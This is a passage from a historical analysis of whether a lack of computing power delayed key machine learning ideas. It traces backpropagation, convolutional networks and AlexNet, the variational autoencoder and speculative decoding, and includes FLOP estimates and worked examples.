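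None of them applied it to neural networks. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, lists Kelley's and Bryson's work together but does not establish whether either man knew of the other's. He considers their methods efficient but incomplete, because they passed derivatives back one stage at a time and did not address connections that skip stages or the savings possible when most connections are absent. He adds that such improvements may have seemed obvious to them.

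Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis filled those gaps, although its subject was rounding errors. A computer rounds the result of each step in a long calculation, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each small error changed the final answer. This effect is the derivative of the final answer with respect to an intermediate result, the same kind of quantity as δ. He recalls that the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park, which suggests that he found it independently. The thesis was written in Finnish and contained working code, so it easily meets the standard of a document from which someone who reads Finnish could build the method.

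Linnainmaa published some of the results in English in 1976, but he did not present them as an efficient way to compute gradients. There was little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Others found the same method, now called the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, both before and after Linnainmaa. Gerardi Ostrowski had used it about five years before him to model chemical processes and published it with colleagues in 1971, and Bernt Speelpenning arrived at it in 1980 through work on compilers. Griewank rediscovered it in the summer of 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much computation as the function itself. Backpropagation was by then well known among neural network researchers, but that had not prevented its rediscovery in another field.

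### Derivations for neural networks

Neural network researchers in the 1960s wanted a way to train hidden layers, but most failed to find one. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron, an early learning network, wrote in 1962 about "back-propagating" errors, but he meant improvised rules rather than the chain rule. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, gives more credit to Shun-ichi Amari, who in 1967 proposed training networks with many layers by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the error. Amari and his student Saito then trained a five-layer network, with two adjustable layers, to separate patterns that a single layer could not. Schmidhuber considers Amari's method more general than backpropagation but usually less efficient.

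Paul Werbos derived backpropagation from an idea of Freud's around 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard. Freud had proposed that if A causes B, an emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the association between them. Werbos translated this into a rule for derivatives. His thesis committee doubted that it would work and later, by his account, objected that it was "too trivial and simple to be worthy of a Harvard Ph.D. thesis". He earned the degree in 1974 by using the method to fit a model of nationalism and political communication.

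Liu and Schmidhuber disagree about how far the thesis applied the method to neural networks. Liu treats it as the original reference for backpropagation in neural networks, while Schmidhuber finds only a preliminary discussion there and dates the first specific application to a paper that Werbos presented in 1981 and published in 1982. Werbos (1988) dates his method to 1974. It is also a little uncertain whether he developed it independently. He had studied control theory, and his committee included Larry Ho, who had written a book with Bryson that covered the earlier methods. By Werbos's account, however, Ho was among the doubters.

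Three more derivations became public in 1985 and 1986. *Learning-Logic* (Parker, 1985), an MIT technical report, presented the method both as a model of neurons in the cortex and as a way to build electronic circuits that learn. Parker had described it in a 1982 invention report, and Stanford had applied for a patent. Yann LeCun published a version in the proceedings of the Cognitiva 85 conference. The third, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), appeared in *Nature* and notes that Parker and LeCun had independently found variants of the procedure. David Rumelhart, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, had worked it out in 1982 by extending a rule for training single-layer networks. He later said he had not known of Werbos's work.

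The publications of 1985 and 1986 look like simultaneous independent discoveries if we consider only those three, but like a series of rediscoveries if we include Linnainmaa and Werbos. If we count private dates as well as publication dates, the discoveries clustered about three years before the well-known publications, since Rumelhart's derivation, Parker's invention report and the publication of Werbos's paper all date from 1982.

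### The dispute over credit

Honda awarded its 2019 prize to Geoffrey Hinton for his work on deep learning. In April 2020 Schmidhuber published a critique arguing that the citation credited Hinton with other people's inventions, including backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports Hinton's reply, which began, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Hinton said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had. He claimed credit for clearly demonstrating that the method could learn interesting internal representations, and said that this had made it popular.

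Hinton and Schmidhuber disagree less about the history than one might expect. Schmidhuber wrote in 2015 that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it and the popularizer for popularizing it. He is talking mainly about who wrote the idea down first, and Hinton about who showed that it worked. But they still disagree on two points. First, Hinton said he and his coauthors didn't cite earlier inventors because they didn't know about them, while Schmidhuber complains that some of the people who republished the method left out the earlier work even in later surveys. Second, Schmidhuber describes the 1986 paper as an experimental analysis of a known method and says that Amari's networks had learned useful internal representations about two decades earlier.

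Schmidhuber is involved in several disputes about credit in deep learning, and he acknowledges that his history may seem to involve a conflict of interest. But Griewank gives much the same account of Linnainmaa, so that claim does not depend on Schmidhuber's word. Hinton's claim about popularity also has outside support. The survey *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) says that researchers invented backpropagation independently at various times and that it became popular mainly through the work of Rumelhart and his coauthors.

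### The compute behind the 1986 demonstration

One of the two tasks in the *Nature* paper was to decide whether a row of six binary digits is symmetric about its middle. No network that connects the inputs directly to the output can do this, because a single digit reveals nothing about symmetry. Rumelhart and colleagues used six inputs, two hidden units and one output. That makes 14 connections, plus a bias (an adjustable constant) for each of the three units that compute something, or 17 weights in all. There are 64 possible rows, and the network learned the task in 1,425 sweeps through all of them. At six operations per weight for each row, the total is

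$$6 \times 17 \times 64 \times 1{,}425 \approx 9.3 \times 10^{6}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Computing the S-shaped curve and a refinement to the weight updates would add perhaps half as much again. Control Data's 6600, the supercomputer of 1964, could do roughly one to three million operations per second, so it would have finished the training run in a few seconds. When Linnainmaa was a student, his university sent its heavy jobs to an IBM 7094 in Copenhagen. If that machine managed roughly 100,000 operations per second, the run would have taken about a minute and a half.

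The paper's other task was larger. It used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, and the network had to complete statements about them, for example by naming Colin's aunts. The layers described in the paper add up to about 630 weights. Training took 1,500 sweeps through 100 statements, or roughly 570 million FLOP, and the network then correctly completed the four statements that Rumelhart and colleagues had held back. The IBM 7094 could have done the training in about an hour and a half.

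These figures cover only the final runs, not the many failed ones that came before. But a hundred attempts at the symmetry task would have taken less than three hours on the IBM machine. Access was a bigger obstacle than speed, at least for students. Werbos took computer courses at Harvard that came with computer time, which was scarce. By 1985, according to Schmidhuber, compute was about 1,000 times cheaper than in 1970, and wealthier laboratories had their first desktop computers.

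### What the figures mean for claims A and B

The history of backpropagation gives little support to claim A, that researchers need compute to think of the idea. Linnainmaa wrote the method down 16 years before the *Nature* paper, and Kelley had most of it ten years before that. If the idea counts as complete only when somebody applies it to neural networks in print, the date moves to 1982 and the discoveries cluster. Even then, none of the discoverers' own accounts mentions a new machine that suggested the idea. Werbos started from Freud, and Rumelhart from a review of old papers on networks. The most we can say for claim A is that Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors, which matter mainly to people with computers, so his problem owed something to the machines of the 1960s.

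A convincing test of backpropagation would have taken minutes in 1970, which also counts against Claim B, that researchers need compute to tell good ideas from bad. Minsky nevertheless gave compute as a reason in a 1991 interview, saying that he knew of Werbos's idea, that it typically took 100,000 repetitions, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. Training the symmetry network involved presenting 91,200 rows in total. If Minsky meant repetitions of this kind, his figure was about right, but that many repetitions were practical for a small network in 1970.

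His other objection was that gradient descent gets stuck in local minima, where every small change makes the error worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Hinton raised the same objection when Rumelhart told him about the method in 1982. No theory could settle the matter, but Rumelhart and colleagues had trained networks on many tasks and reported that they very rarely got stuck in poor solutions, and that adding a few connections usually provided a way around them. Liu suggests that researchers in the 1960s would have learned this too if they had had cheap compute and data. I think this is the better argument for claim B, because removing a general suspicion takes far more runs than a single demonstration does.

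 It still cannot account for the whole delay, since hardly anyone with access to a large computer tried.

A more basic obstacle, unrelated to compute, was that most early researchers modelled a neuron as a switch that is either off or on. The output of such a switch is flat except at the jump, so its derivative is zero and there is no gradient to send backwards. Bernard Widrow, who spent years trying to train two-layer networks, said that his group would have dearly loved to have backpropagation, but that it could not work with the sharp switches they used. When Werbos proposed smooth units to Minsky in the early 1970s, Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator". The method conflicted with what the field accepted about neurons, which is close to what Stent meant by prematurity.

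### Why 1985 and 1986

Cheaper computers are one explanation for the cluster of publications, and Hinton's recollections partly support it. He preferred his own invention, the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random, and said he would have gone on believing in it if computer simulations had not shown that it learned very slowly. Terrence Sejnowski, his collaborator on that work, tried backpropagation after Rumelhart showed it to him in 1983 and found it about ten times faster. Cheaper computers helped by exposing the weakness of a rival method, a form of claim B that an estimate for backpropagation alone would not capture.

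But Hinton had computers in 1982 and still took about three years to change his mind about backpropagation. When he asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, they all refused, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend. His first test was a network that had to copy eight inputs to eight outputs through three hidden units. The weights did not look as he expected, and he nearly gave up before he noticed that the error was zero.

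Renewed interest in networks is at least as good an explanation. Rumelhart became interested at a conference in June 1979, gave himself five years to study the subject, and began reading the literature with Hinton and the psychologist James McClelland. He concluded that training more than one layer was the central problem. With several capable people working on that problem, it is not surprising that more than one of them found a solution.

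Contact between the groups also affected the timing. Rumelhart told Hinton and Sejnowski about the method directly, so their work with it was not independent of his. The *Nature* paper cites LeCun's conference paper and a personal communication from Parker, which shows that the groups knew of each other's results by 1986, though not that anyone had copied them. We can't tell from the evidence how much each of these three explanations contributed, and they probably reinforced each other.

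### The first wave of use

Backpropagation spread quickly among people who already cared about neural networks. By mid-1987 it was the most popular way to train networks with hidden layers. Sejnowski used it for NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud and appeared on prime-time television. People warned him that a network with 18,629 weights would memorize its examples and fail on new ones, but NETtalk generalized well. Alex Waibel applied backpropagation to speech in 1987, and Widrow returned to neural networks when he heard about it.

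NETtalk supports claim B better than the symmetry network does. Training a network the size of NETtalk on as many examples as the symmetry network used would take about 10 billion FLOP, or more than a day on the IBM 7094. A researcher in 1970 could have shown colleagues that backpropagation worked, but would have found it much harder to produce a demonstration suitable for television.

Minsky and his coauthor Seymour Papert were still unconvinced in 1988, when they wrote that backpropagation was merely a particular way to compute a gradient and did not escape the basic limits of hill-climbing. The method was in regular use by then, but mostly in networks with few layers. Schmidhuber counts four decades from Linnainmaa's thesis until researchers widely accepted backpropagation for training deep networks. Neural networks came into general use only after 2012.

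## Convolutional networks, from 1980 to 2012

In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima published the basic design of the convolutional network, which applies the same few weights at every position in an image. Banks were using a later version to read cheques in the 1990s. In September 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won a photograph recognition contest by a very wide margin, and this result brought neural networks into general use. Compute grew enormously between 1980 and 2012, but so did collections of labelled images, and chips changed in kind as well as in speed. There are therefore serious explanations for the wait other than a lack of compute.

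### Convolution, weight sharing and pooling

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum:

$$y_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{a}\sum_{c} w_{ac}\, x_{i+a,\,j+c}\Big)$$

Here x is the image, w is the filter, b is a bias and y is the output, known as a feature map. Taking the larger of the sum and zero is a common modern choice, and the networks of the 1980s often used an S-shaped curve instead. Suppose the image is a vertical pen stroke, 1 stands for ink, and the filter looks for the left edge of a stroke:

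$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

With no bias, the filter gives 0 in the top left corner. One step to the right it covers blank paper on its left and ink on its right, and gives 2. The next position gives −2, which the layer replaces with 0. Every row comes out the same:

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0&0\\0&2&0&0\\0&2&0&0\\0&2&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

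Weight sharing means that the layer uses the same four weights in W at all 16 positions. If each of the 16 outputs had its own weight for each of the 25 pixels, the layer would need 400 weights, and many more examples to set them well. Sharing reduces the number of weights but not the amount of arithmetic, because the layer performs a new multiplication each time it reuses a weight. To estimate training compute for such a network, we therefore have to count its connections rather than its weights.

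Pooling shrinks the feature map. Keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block of Y leaves

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the stroke moves one pixel to the left, P stays the same, but if it moves one pixel to the right, the 2s move to the other column. So pooling makes the network tolerate some small shifts, and several rounds of convolution and pooling make it tolerate larger ones.

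### From the neocognitron to the digit readers

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network modelled on what physiologists had found in the visual system of animals. The network had three stages, each with one layer of cells that detected features and another layer of cells that responded if any of several neighbouring detectors did. Cells in the same plane shared their weights. The network already used the function that turns negative sums into zero. Fukushima had published preliminary reports in 1979, so he arguably first wrote the idea down a year before the date people usually give.

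The neocognitron learned without labels or backpropagation. It strengthened the weights of whichever cell responded most strongly and copied the change to the rest of that cell's plane. After Fukushima showed it the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, it recognised them in other positions and with moderate distortion. It could recognise all ten digits only with careful tuning. Fukushima presumed that more planes of cells would fix this, but the computer did not have enough memory for him to try.

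This is the kind of complaint we would expect if a lack of compute was holding an idea back, although the shortage was more of memory than of speed. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the five-digit experiment needed about 250 million operations, which a supercomputer of 1964 could have done in a few minutes. Bill Highleyman, an engineer at Bell Labs, arguably had a form of convolutional network even earlier, in his doctoral work around 1959. He considered the project a failure because the computers of the time were not powerful enough, and moved on to other things.

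What the neocognitron mainly lacked was a good way to train it for a particular task. Once backpropagation became popular, researchers soon combined it with shared weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described the combination in 1986, and Waibel used it for speech the next year. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, then trained a network on digits from American mail. It had about 9,760 weights and 64,000 connections, and it made 23 passes through 7,291 examples, so the training run took roughly

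$$6 \times 64{,}000 \times 7{,}291 \times 23 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{10}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A Sun workstation needed three days for this. The network then misread 5% of the 2,007 digits in the test set.

The same group soon built a second version. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) compares it to the neocognitron with backpropagation added. It followed each convolutional layer with a layer that averaged neighbouring values, and it had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. After rejecting the 9% of handwritten digits it classified with the least confidence, the network misclassified 1% of the rest. That error rate is slightly optimistic, because the group chose the rejection threshold using the test set. The trained network ran on an ordinary signal-processing chip and classified more than 30 digits a second.

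### Graphics chips and AlexNet

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip with many simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw video games, which involves repeating the same calculation for many pixels, much as a convolutional layer does. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network on a GPU in 2004. In 2006 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft trained convolutional networks on a GPU up to about four times faster than on a conventional processor.

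The gains became much larger over the next few years. Dan Cireşan, working in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, built a fast GPU version that won a Chinese handwriting recognition contest in May 2011 and a traffic sign recognition contest that August. It made about half as many mistakes as people on the traffic signs. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) lists four contest wins for the network by September 2012. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in that record, but contest results are easy to check.

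Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. The contest they entered used about 1.2 million training photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 categories, and allowed each program five guesses per photograph. AlexNet's five guesses all missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had five convolutional layers and three ordinary ones. It did not fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia GTX 580, a graphics card for video games, so the team split it across two cards and trained it for five to six days.

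The network had about 700 million connections and was trained on the photographs in roughly 90 passes. This took around 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP, seven million times as much as training the first digit reader. At the speed of the 1989 workstation, it would have taken nearly 60,000 years.

### Bank cheques or photographs

The date of demonstration at scale depends on the task. For reading bank cheques, a system that combined convolutional networks with other statistical models was already in commercial use by 1997, when Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio described it in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) reported record accuracy and said the system read several million cheques a day. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes a book by the journalist Cade Metz, according to which the technology at one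 point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States.

By that standard, the demonstration came in the 1990s, about 17 years after 1980. But as Understanding AI also recounts, attempts to apply neural networks to larger and more complex images went badly. Researchers who worked on photographs had good reason to be unimpressed by results on cheques, which contain only ten kinds of small, well-separated symbols on a fairly plain background. For them, the demonstration came in 2012, after a wait of 32 years, though someone interested in traffic signs could date it to 2011.

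*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that methods often look superior because of the benchmarks people happen to use, and that a fashionable method then attracts more tuning, which improves its results further. The choice of benchmark does matter, but here it was not arbitrary, because photographs are harder than digits. AlexNet's training run shows roughly how much harder. The date when there was enough compute for convolutional networks therefore depends on the task, since there was enough for digits in 1989 and for photographs around 2010.

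The date of adoption depends less on the choice. Convolutional networks became common in one industry through cheque reading, but most computer vision researchers kept using other methods. A commentary in Communications of the ACM describes the AlexNet paper as the one "that led the field of computer vision to embrace deep learning".

### Data as the missing ingredient

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed that progress in AI had mostly been limited by the availability of data. His Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, compares the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset for six well-known advances. The years in brackets below are the lags.

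| Advance | Algorithm | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 (10) | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 1991 (3) |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 1983 (14) | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 (6) |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 1988 (17) | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, 2005 (0) |
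| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 (20) | 8.6 million documents, 2010 (1) |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 (25) | ImageNet, 2010 (4) |
| DeepMind plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 (23) | Collection of over fifty games, 2013 (2) |

The average lag is about 18 years for the algorithms and under 3 for the datasets. Wissner-Gross cautiously infers that the published algorithms became useful only once good data was available.

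Every case on the list is a famous success. To learn whether new datasets bring breakthroughs, we would also need to look at the datasets that led to none. People also tend to build a dataset when they think a problem can nearly be solved, so a short lag before the breakthrough may partly reflect their good judgement about timing.

The choice of first paper is a bigger problem. Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm by an ancestor, often a distant one, and each dataset by its latest edition. Watson's documents included Wikipedia, which had existed since 2001, and Project Gutenberg, which is decades older, but he counts from an update in 2010. He dates GoogLeNet's algorithm to 1989, although the network resembled AlexNet far more than it resembled a digit reader. If we count GoogLeNet's algorithm from AlexNet in 2012, DeepMind's from its first deep version of Q-learning in 2013, and Watson's documents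 from the launch of Wikipedia, the average lag falls to about 11 years for algorithms and rises to just over 4 for datasets. We could equally well date GoogLeNet's algorithm from the neocognitron instead of the 1989 paper, which would raise the average for algorithms.

Some of the datasets were also useless without the right hardware. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million chess positions a second on custom chips, and that speed contributed more to its victory than a library of old games did. Nvidia released the GTX 580 in late 2010, the year of the first ImageNet contest. A third column for hardware would show a two-year lag for AlexNet, the same as the lag from the contest data, so we couldn't tell from the comparison whether the field had been waiting for the data or the hardware.

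The ImageNet contest offers a better test, since all the entrants had the same photographs. Teams using other methods won in 2010 and 2011 with error rates of about 28% and 26%. In 2012 AlexNet had an error rate of 15%, while the runner-up was still at 26%. Data alone could not have produced that gap, although without ImageNet a network of AlexNet's size would have had too few examples to learn from.

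Face detection is stronger evidence that data can drive an advance. Around 2001, three quite different algorithms solved the problem about equally well and with little computing power. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer scientist Alexei Efros attributes their success to training data that finally included enough images without faces. If he is right, data alone can explain some advances, but the ImageNet contest suggests that it does not fully explain the success of convolutional networks.

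### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. By the same reasoning, a good idea can look like a failure for decades because it does not suit the machines of the day. Conventional processors carry out varied instructions one after another very quickly, so they are a poor fit for neural networks, which need enormous numbers of identical multiplications.

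Hooker's best evidence comes from two experiments. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that learned, among other things, to detect cats. A year later another group did a comparable task with a few machines and four GPUs. A post on Computer Architecture Today makes the same point by comparing AlexNet's two GPUs with a Google system that used tens of thousands of conventional cores in the same year.

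These comparisons show that the necessary arithmetic had long been possible without GPUs, though at greater expense. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, performed about 10^12 operations a second on a standard test. At that speed, it would have trained AlexNet in about five days. But it cost tens of millions of dollars and was built to simulate nuclear weapons, whereas a GTX 580 cost about $500. A vision researcher in 1997 had no realistic way to get that much compute. The timing of a demonstration depends on the price of the kind of operation the idea needs, and a graph of the world's fastest machines would date AlexNet about fifteen years too early.

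The lottery argument explains the years between 2006 and 2011 less well. GPUs could already train convolutional networks, but few people tried, partly because early GPUs were only a few times faster than CPUs and partly because they were difficult to program until Nvidia released general-purpose tools in 2007. Andrej Karpathy's forum post *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* calls this sort of shared software and hardware the "dark matter" of progress, meaning that it contributes a lot but gets little credit.

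*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes AlexNet as the tipping point at which deep learning began to benefit from GPUs, and raises the concern that chips built for today's dominant designs will hold back others. Convolutional networks may owe some of their success after 2012 to their fit with GPUs. But they had already beaten the alternatives at reading cheques on computers poorly suited to them, so at least in this case the hardware lottery seems to have done more to delay a good idea than to make an idea succeed by luck.

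### The 1989 network with modern methods

If later techniques explain the delay, they should have made a big difference even on the computers of 1989. Karpathy rebuilt the first digit reader in 2022 to test this. The original data had probably been lost, so he shrank digits from a similar collection to the same size. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days, and the network misread 4.09% of the test digits, reasonably close to the original 5%.

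He then kept the network size and the number of training examples fixed and added modern methods one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern measure of error for choosing between categories | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of the step for each weight | 23 | 3.59% |
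| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout, which switches off random units in training, and the max(0, ·) function | 80 | 1.59% |

The error fell by about 60%. Karpathy estimated that the improved version would have taken nearly 12 days on the original workstation, which is slow but feasible. He found that the max(0, ·) function made little difference by itself, so dropout probably accounts for most of the improvement in the last step. At this size, a more recent image network built on the Transformer couldn't match the convolutional one. He also thought that several other famous inventions, such as residual connections, matter only in much larger networks.

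Training on 50,000 examples instead of 7,291 also reduced the error, to 2.74% without any of the modern methods and 1.25% with them. Karpathy notes that the extra data would not have made the finished network any slower to use. But it would have made training much slower. His 100 passes through the larger set covered 30 times as many examples as the original run and would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation, so even at this tiny scale the benefits of data depended on compute.

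The re-run shows that better techniques could have improved the digit reader in 1989 on the machines of the time, although the 60% may be slightly too high because Karpathy saw the test results as he went along. It is much weaker evidence about why nobody used those techniques, because he knew in advance which methods were worth trying. A researcher in 1989 would have had to search for them, and one workstation could complete about 120 three-day runs a year. A laptop that needs 90 seconds per run could complete about 350,000. If researchers discover techniques like dropout mainly by trial and error, a large part of compute's contribution is the number of experiments it allows, which the FLOP count of the final run does not include.

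After those improvements, Karpathy ran out of easy gains and concluded that going much further would have required a bigger network and a bigger computer. The techniques still mattered at larger scale. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that on ImageNet, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months.

### Compute for testing and compute for adoption

Claim B, that researchers need compute to tell good ideas from bad ones, fits the case of photographs well. People had known about convolutional networks for decades but disagreed about whether they would work on difficult images, and smaller experiments had been discouraging. Once GPUs made larger experiments affordable, Cireşan's group and Krizhevsky's both produced striking results within about a year and a half. The results were not fully independent, since the AlexNet paper cites Cireşan's work, but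 their timing is roughly what the claim predicts. AlexNet won by such a wide margin that a considerably smaller network might also have won, so the test may have been affordable a few years earlier, though it could hardly have taken place before ImageNet appeared in 2009.

The claim fits digit recognition less well. The 1989 training run would have taken six to eighteen hours on a 1964 supercomputer. The nine-year delay after the neocognitron was therefore mainly a wait for backpropagation to become popular, though Fukushima's shortage of memory may have contributed.

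Claim C, that compute makes an idea worth adopting, helps explain why banks adopted convolutional networks well before most vision researchers did. In the 1990s, a digit reader that ran on one ordinary chip was worth having, but a network for photographs performed worse than rival methods with the compute people could then afford. Claim C explains little about the spread after 2012, because AlexNet needed only two gaming cards, which most laboratories could already afford. Vision researchers switched within about two years because a public result had convinced them.

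## Variational autoencoders and speculative decoding, two pairs of twin papers

In December 2013, *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) described the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new data resembling its examples. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) described essentially the same method the following month. Speculative decoding, a way to make language models write faster, also appeared in two papers, one from a team at Google Research in November 2022 and one from a team at DeepMind in February 2023.

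Both pairs are twins, with gaps much shorter than the year the definition allows. Claim A, that researchers need compute to think of an idea, predicts such coincidences. But the first pair needed very little compute, and in the second pair compute mattered mainly because it had created the problem both teams were trying to solve.

### The random step in a variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input, such as an image, into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code. In the variational version, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random draw z from the bell curve that these describe. Training maximises

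$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the input x from z. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q moves away from a fixed standard bell curve p. Because of the penalty, anyone can later draw z from p and run the decoder to get a new image.

Backpropagation needs to know how z changes when μ or σ changes slightly, and an ordinary random draw provides no such derivative. Both papers solve this by moving the randomness outside the network:

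$$z = \mu + \sigma\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is noise drawn from a standard bell curve and does not depend on the network. If μ rises by a small amount, z rises by the same amount, and if σ rises, z changes by ε times that rise, so the chain rule works as usual.

An older method could already estimate the gradient, but its estimates were very noisy. Suppose we want to know how the average of z² changes with μ when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. The right answer is 2. The new method estimates it from each draw as 2z, and the older one as z²(z − μ)/σ². Both are right on average, but the variance is 1 for the new method and about 22 for the older one, so the older method needs about 22 times as many draws to be equally precise. Rezende and colleagues show that this disadvantage grows as the code gets longer. The trick therefore saves compute, so there was as much reason to look for it when compute was scarce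 as when it was plentiful.

### What the experiments cost

Kingma and Welling trained their main network on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They report that a million training examples took 20 to 40 minutes on an Intel processor running at an effective 4 × 10^10 operations a second, which comes to between 5 × 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP. Counting weights gives a much lower figure, about 5 × 10^12 FLOP per million examples. With 500 hidden units on each side and a code of 20 numbers, the network has about 800,000 weights, and each weight takes six operations per example.

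A run through ten million examples would then take between 5 × 10^13 and 10^15 FLOP. Even the upper figure is less than a four-hundredth of what AlexNet had used the year before. A fast personal computer of the early 2000s, at 10^9 operations a second, would have needed between 14 hours and 11 days. MNIST had been available since the late 1990s, so researchers could have run this test about a decade earlier. According to Rezende and colleagues, the method takes about as much computation per example as an ordinary autoencoder of the same shape, so it needed no better hardware than researchers were already using to train those.

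It is less clear that these experiments count as a demonstration at scale. Rezende and colleagues scored models by how improbable they made unseen digits, so lower scores are better. Their best model scored 86.6, against 91.3 for wake-sleep, the closest older method. Another established type of network did slightly better, at 84.6. The task was also easy by the standards of 2014.

### What both groups had to work with

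Most parts of the variational autoencoder were much older than 2013. Wake-sleep, from 1995, already paired a network that infers codes with one that generates data, but it trained them on two objectives that did not combine into a single one. The mathematics of the random step goes back at least to theorems by Robert Price in 1958 and Georges Bonnet in 1964. Operations researchers used the same step in the 1980s under the name "pathwise gradients", and Alex Graves applied the theorems to large neural networks in 2011. Rezende and colleagues cite Price, Bonnet and Graves, and remark that the identities "do not appear to be widely used".

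The two papers therefore nearly coincide if the idea is the combination, a pair of networks trained together through the random step, as with Merton's steamboat. The random step alone was first written down decades earlier, so if that counts as the idea, it has no twin in 2013.

The reference lists suggest that several people had begun working on related parts of the same problem and were reading each other's work. Apart from their citations of each other, the two papers share six references, five of them from 2012 or later. The shared references include work on reducing noise in gradient estimates, on fitting probabilistic models with small batches of data, and on using autoencoders to generate data. Tim Salimans and David Knowles had also used a similar version of the random step in 2013, for a narrower class of problems.

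Compute may still have had an indirect effect. Rezende and colleagues write that they exploited recent advances in deep learning, and they used dropout and the max(0, ·) function, both of which AlexNet had helped to make popular. AlexNet's success also drew people and money into neural networks. This is a plausible reason for the date, but compute would then have mattered by making the field more popular. Neither paper describes an experiment on a larger machine that suggested the idea.

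### Drafting with a small model and checking with a large one

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory. *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2024), written by the technique's inventors at Google Research, explains that modern AI chips can do hundreds of operations for every byte they read, while a language model needs only a few when it is writing. Most of the chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle while it waits for memory.

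*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a way to use the idle units. A small, fast model drafts the next k tokens, and the large model then processes all of them in one pass. This pass takes about as long as producing a single token because the large model's weights are read only once. The procedure keeps the drafted tokens before the first rejected one, and the large model supplies one more.

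The difficult part is to do this without changing what the large model would have written. Suppose the large model gives "blue" a probability of 70% and "grey" 30%, while the small one gives them 90% and 10%. The rule accepts a drafted token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p_{\text{large}}}{p_{\text{small}}}\right)$$

The small model drafts "blue" 90% of the time, and the rule accepts it in seven cases out of nine, so "blue" is accepted 70% of the time overall. The small model drafts "grey" the other 10% of the time, and the rule always accepts it. In the remaining 20% of cases, the rule rejects "blue" and chooses among the tokens to which the small model gave too low a probability. Here that leaves only "grey", which brings its total to 30%. The output has exactly the large model's probabilities, and the rule accepted 80% of the drafts.

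If each token has the same chance a of acceptance, regardless of the others, the average number of tokens per pass of the large model is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

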